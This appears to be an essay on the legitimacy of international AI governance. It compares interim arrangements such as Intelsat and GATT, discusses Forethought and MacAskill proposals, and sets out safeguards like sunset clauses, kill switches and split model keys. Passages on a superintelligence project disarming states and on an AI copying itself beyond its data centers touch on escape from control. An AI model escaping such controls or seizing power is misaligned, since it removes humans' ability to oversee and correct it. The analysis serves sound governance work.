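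The public does not always notice an institution's defects quickly. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries and found that most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic, although many scholars do. The scholars may be applying too strict a standard, but the gap shows that public confidence can coexist with serious defects. In experiments in 2021 with more than 32,000 people in ten countries, Ghassim found that favorable statements by the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization did not by themselves raise support, but generally did cancel out the damage from protests and from criticism by governments. An unjust AI body could use such statements to offset accurate criticism.

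Defenders of this research reply that no institution can govern for long unless people accept it, however good its claim to rule. MIRI's ban would depend on engineers reporting secret projects, companies surrendering chips and legislatures paying for inspections every year. If most people in a country thought the ban was illegitimate, that country's government would be under pressure to cheat or leave, and inspectors would have to find hidden computers without local help.

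The reply is sound for a ban, though some unpopular governments have lasted for decades by force. It is weaker for a project that builds superintelligence. Such a project might no longer need many engineers, soldiers or taxpayers, and the public might then be unable to bring down a ruler by refusing to cooperate. Before the system was built, founders who wanted public acceptance to restrain MAGIC would have to give people a way to withdraw that acceptance, such as a vote on renewing the mandate.

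## Interim authority with later approval

A few states could start an AI body immediately under temporary terms, and a wider group of states could approve permanent terms later. The satellite consortium Intelsat began this way in 1964, and Forethought has proposed that an AGI project do the same. Supporters hope this approach can combine the speed of a small agreement with the consent that only slower procedures can give.

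Interim authority differs from emergency powers, which a constitution or statute gives to an existing government during a crisis. When the crisis ends, the normal rules return, but a new AI body would have no normal rules to return to. Interim authority also differs from asking for forgiveness afterwards, as a company would if it built a superintelligence and then asked the public to accept it. The founders of an interim body get permission from one another first and promise to seek wider approval later. But if Germany signed the interim agreement and Indonesia did not, the founders would still be asking Indonesians for forgiveness.

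### Intelsat's temporary terms

In August 1962 Congress provided for Comsat, a private company under government supervision, to build a global satellite system with other countries. According to Pelton's *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025), the United States first expected to make a separate deal with each country. European governments instead negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks because it wanted a quick agreement and expected them to demand one vote per country.

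The interim agreement opened for signature on August 20, 1964, and entered into force the same day, because only two governments had to join. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members, all in Western Europe except the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's quota set both its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

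The governing committee tried to act unanimously, and otherwise decided most matters by a majority of votes cast. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the committee was deadlocked for sixty days on certain urgent matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, the exact total those three countries held. Europe could therefore delay the first satellites, but could block them only by winning over one of the three.

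Other countries could join, and the existing members' quotas would shrink to make room. But the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so their joining could reduce the American share only to about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

In return for this control, the United States agreed to renegotiate later. The committee had to report its recommendations for permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, and the American government had to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. The target date for permanent terms was January 1, 1970, but the interim agreement had no expiry date and would last until its replacement took effect.

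### How far American control fell

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. By then American officials knew they could not keep all their power. In an internal position paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, Doyle and Miller (1968) judged that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable". They suggested capping any country's share of the votes at 50% and advised giving up the veto only in exchange for something valuable, such as several more years with Comsat as manager.

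The Intelsat conference began in February 1969. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation, said an earlier head had expected to finish in one meeting. The talks took 27 months, during which Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79. Japan and Australia produced the main compromise in 1970, and the final text opened for signature in August 1971.

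The INTELSAT agreement entered into force on February 12, 1973, three years after the original target, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). By then two-thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
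|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Can the United States carry ordinary decisions with its own votes? | Yes, if enough members attend | No |
| Can it block important decisions? | Yes, alone | Only with at least three other board members |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Assembly with one vote per country | None | Meets every two years to consider general policy |

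The renegotiation was a real transfer of power. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have refused any new agreement and kept the 1964 terms in force. It probably gave way because it still needed its partners. A global telephone system is of little use without foreign telephone companies and ground stations. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and Europe was developing satellites of its own.

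Forethought notes that both sides expected American dominance to decline, which made the bargain attractive. The United States got control of the early decisions it cared about most, and Europe got a second negotiation when it expected to be stronger. If an AGI project increased the American lead, the allies would be weaker when they renegotiated.

### Provisional treaties

States can also start carrying out a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree. Belgium, for example, applied Intelsat's interim agreement provisionally from February 1965, before completing its own approval. A state can normally stop applying a treaty provisionally by notifying the other states that it does not intend to join.

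These obligations can be as binding as those of a treaty in force. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaching the treaty in the takeover of the oil company Yukos. An AI treaty applied provisionally could therefore create serious duties before most parliaments had voted.

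The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 shows how long a provisional arrangement can last. Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, began applying it on January 1, 1948. They expected an International Trade Organization to take it over, and more than fifty states signed that organization's charter in Havana in March 1948. But President Truman stopped seeking Congress's approval in 1950, and the charter never took effect. GATT remained provisional for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

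Congress did not approve the permanent institution, but the temporary arrangement, GATT, survived and grew to 128 members. In several trade laws of the 1950s, Congress stated that it was neither approving nor disapproving GATT.

GATT's defenders can reply that a government could leave on sixty days' notice and that countries kept choosing to join. This continuing consent may have made up for the missing approval. Leaving an AI monopoly would be much worse for a country, because it might lose all access to advanced AI.

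### Temporary terms for AGI

In his draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, written for Forethought, William MacAskill describes the arrangement as interim. Members would have to agree permanent terms within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues for waiting on the grounds that designing a good world government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and that people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

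The deadline for permanent terms is weaker than it looks. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. If the committee chose 2029, the founders would have until 2034 to agree on them, but superintelligence might arrive within months of AGI. The draft also sets no penalty for missing the deadline and no rule for who runs the project if negotiations fail. Intelsat missed its target by three years even though its members had to begin negotiating by a fixed date.

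Under MacAskill's other proposal, the negotiations would take place earlier. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarizes it as an international convention that would begin when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The convention would prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly accelerates technological progress, including its own improvement. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks, investment and economic data to decide when that period was beginning.

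The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at that point and hosting the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, protections for democracy and the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. The United States would probably still have the most influence over the results.

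The panel is meant to act within a brief period, because political leaders might not take the danger seriously before then, and one country might already be too powerful to bargain with afterward. MacAskill also hopes AI could help the delegates deliberate much faster than they could today.

A month is very short for this agenda. In 1945, delegates from fifty countries took two months to finish the UN Charter, working from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. The Charter took another four months to enter into force. In a month, an AI convention could at best produce texts for governments to sign. Governments could apply them provisionally while their parliaments considered them, but only where domestic law allowed it.

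### MacAskill's objections and replies

One objection MacAskill raises to the convention is that the leading country has little reason to pause. He replies that a pause could reduce the risk that rivals steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. Its political leaders may also have a personal reason to pause, if they fear losing their positions in an intelligence explosion. A pause would appeal most to a government whose lead could survive a month's delay but wasn't secure enough for it to ignore its rivals. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but admits that the plan could fail if it isn't.

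A related worry is that rivals would have an extra month to steal models. MacAskill thinks they would gain more by attending the convention than by stealing. That may be true of a country that expects good terms, but one that expects the United States to dictate the terms has less reason not to steal.

The most serious objection is that the treaties would have no force because the United States would soon have all the power. MacAskill replies that the United States might choose to keep its promises, and that the delegates could agree on means of enforcement, such as moving further AI development into an international project. Relying on those promises would leave everyone else dependent on American goodwill. Enforcement is the better answer, but the convention would have only a month to design a project with working physical safeguards, and the founders would have to build it before the balance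 of power shifted.

The plan also suits only a "medium-speed" takeoff, in which AI becomes dramatically more capable over several months or a few years. If this took days or weeks, the convention might begin too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could be enough. MacAskill thinks a medium-speed takeoff is most likely and suggests that governments could make the pause start automatically. This would save time at the start, but the delegates would still have only a month.

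MacAskill regards regulating these issues now as the most compelling alternative to a convention. A later convention would have better information, more political attention and help from AI. Governments can do much of the work in advance either way, and a convention would be more likely to succeed if it opened with finished drafts rather than just an agenda.

### Can later approval authorize the body?

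The argument for interim authority has four premises:

1. Waiting for broad approval before starting the body would be dangerous.
2. A small group of states may therefore act for everyone for a limited time.
3. The later vote will give other states a real choice.
4. The body will give way if they refuse.

If all four are true, founders can start the body now and leave it to the later vote to authorize or end it.

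The danger of waiting is a better argument for an interim ban, which states can lift if the wider group objects, than for an interim project. Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which MacAskill accepts would accelerate AI development. It would also have more control over when to stop. That trade may be worthwhile, but states would then be hurrying partly because of a danger that the project had brought closer.

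An emergency justifies only limited action. Someone who sees a stranger step in front of a bus may pull her back without asking, but this does not entitle them to choose where she lives. Similarly, a small group of states might be justified in stopping a dangerous training run or guarding existing models against theft, but choosing the values of a superintelligence that will affect everyone goes far beyond such emergency measures.

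Whether the later vote offers a real choice depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose Brazil values fair permanent terms at 10, the terms on offer at 5 and continuing under the interim terms at 4. If the interim terms continue after a refusal, Brazil will accept a bad offer. If refusal closes the project and leaves Brazil with an alternative worth 7, it can refuse and seek better terms. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, refusal preserved American control, but the other members had alternatives. Countries that had stopped training advanced AI and come to depend on the project's models might not have any alternatives.

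The last premise is the hardest to defend. According to Forethought, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a competing system. If the wider group then voted no, it could not enforce the result, and the project would decide for itself whether to return power to others. Its leaders might still keep their promise to step down, but that would mean giving up more power than anyone has ever held, and everyone else would have to trust them to do it without having chosen them.

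The atomic bomb is a more worrying precedent than Intelsat. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Britain joined the American bomb project and neither country would use the weapon without the other's consent. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement. In 1946, after the bomb was built, Congress passed an act that ended most sharing of nuclear information, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. The United States was then far more powerful than Britain, but not more powerful than every other state combined, as a project with superintelligence might be.

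### Safeguards against permanence

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless those entitled to decide renew it. Adding one to an interim AI body's mandate would improve the later vote, because deadlock would end the body instead of extending it. Such clauses can work, as when the American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress had not renewed it. But a renewal vote can also make a power permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members to decide, 25 years after it took effect, whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could instead require a new vote every three years.

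The expiry date would have to stop the machines as well as end the body's legal rights. If engineers could make the system secure, each data center might need a digital license that several states had to renew every month. Training would then stop if the states did nothing. An interim ban, by contrast, would need to stay in force if states did nothing, because an accidental lapse could restart the AI race. Its monitoring could continue for a short fixed period while states negotiated.

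Forethought's kill switches are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the data centers after AGI. The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends on how many leaders must act together. If any one of nine could shut down the project, and each had a 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). Requiring three leaders to agree would cut that chance to less than 1% if their mistakes were independent, but it would also make a justified shutdown harder.

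Switches work only while the AI depends on the data centers they control. Using them would be too late if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or designed weapons for whoever controlled it. Half the project's computing power would be on American territory, where soldiers could guard technicians disconnecting the switches.

Splitting the encrypted model among the founders would address theft more directly. Under Forethought's plan, decrypting it would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine could block it. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so splitting the stored copy would do less to protect a copy already in use. A government that knew the training methods could also train a replacement, though this would take time and a great many chips.

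None of these safeguards would protect outsiders if the founders acted together. If the rest of the world rejected the permanent terms, all nine founders might prefer to continue, and they would hold every key. To prevent this, some keys would have to go to countries outside the project. For example, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia could each hold one, and the project might need at least two of them to agree before running its most capable models after the sunset date.

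The surest protection would be to limit what the interim body may build. It could guard models, stop unapproved training and do safety research, but it could not train a system that might make it stronger than its members until the wider group approved. Like the United States in Intelsat, it would then give way because it still needed other countries. This would work only if the strongest outside developers also paused, since the founders would otherwise fear losing to them.

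### A staged timetable

Founders could seek several kinds of approval in sequence. An executive agreement would start the body, the UN General Assembly would consider endorsing it, citizens in many countries would deliberate on the permanent terms, and states would then ratify them. The table bases the length of each step on a precedent and assumes that work began on December 5, 2026. The last column replaces Intelsat's two years for the first step with roughly four weeks, the time between Churchill proposing the main terms of the Quebec Agreement and the agreement being signed.

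| Step | Precedent | Duration | Finished | Finished with a four-week first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement | Intelsat's interim terms, 1962–1964 | 24 months | December 2028 | January 2027 |
| UN endorsement | Resolution on the AI panel and Dialogue, 2025 | 8 months | August 2029 | September 2027 |
| Deliberation in many countries | Conference on the Future of Europe, 2021–2022 | 12 months | August 2030 | September 2028 |
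| Ratification | Intelsat's permanent terms, 1971–1973 | 18 months | February 2032 | March 2030 |

Even these dates are optimistic. They leave 20 months between the executive agreement and the start of ratification, but Intelsat's members needed 27 months to negotiate their permanent terms. If these negotiations also took 27 months, ratification would finish in September 2032, or in October 2030 with the four-week start. The UN precedent was also a resolution that imposed no limits on anyone, and endorsing an AI monopoly would be much more contentious.

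The four-week start also has a drawback. Roosevelt and Churchill could move quickly partly because they told almost nobody, and Congress later undid much of what they had agreed. An executive agreement that Congress and the allied parliaments had debated might take several months longer but would be harder to abandon.

Staging would therefore speed up the body's use of power much more than it would speed up approval of that power. The body would operate for more than three years before ratification, and many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research within that time. To keep the later votes meaningful, the founders could tie each approval to a new power. The executive agreement would allow the body to secure models and stop outside training runs. The body would need UN endorsement and public deliberation before any training run above an agreed limit, and ratification before any attempt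 to build superintelligence. If states refused to ratify, the body's temporary powers would expire on the sunset date, and it would have no superintelligence it could use to keep them.
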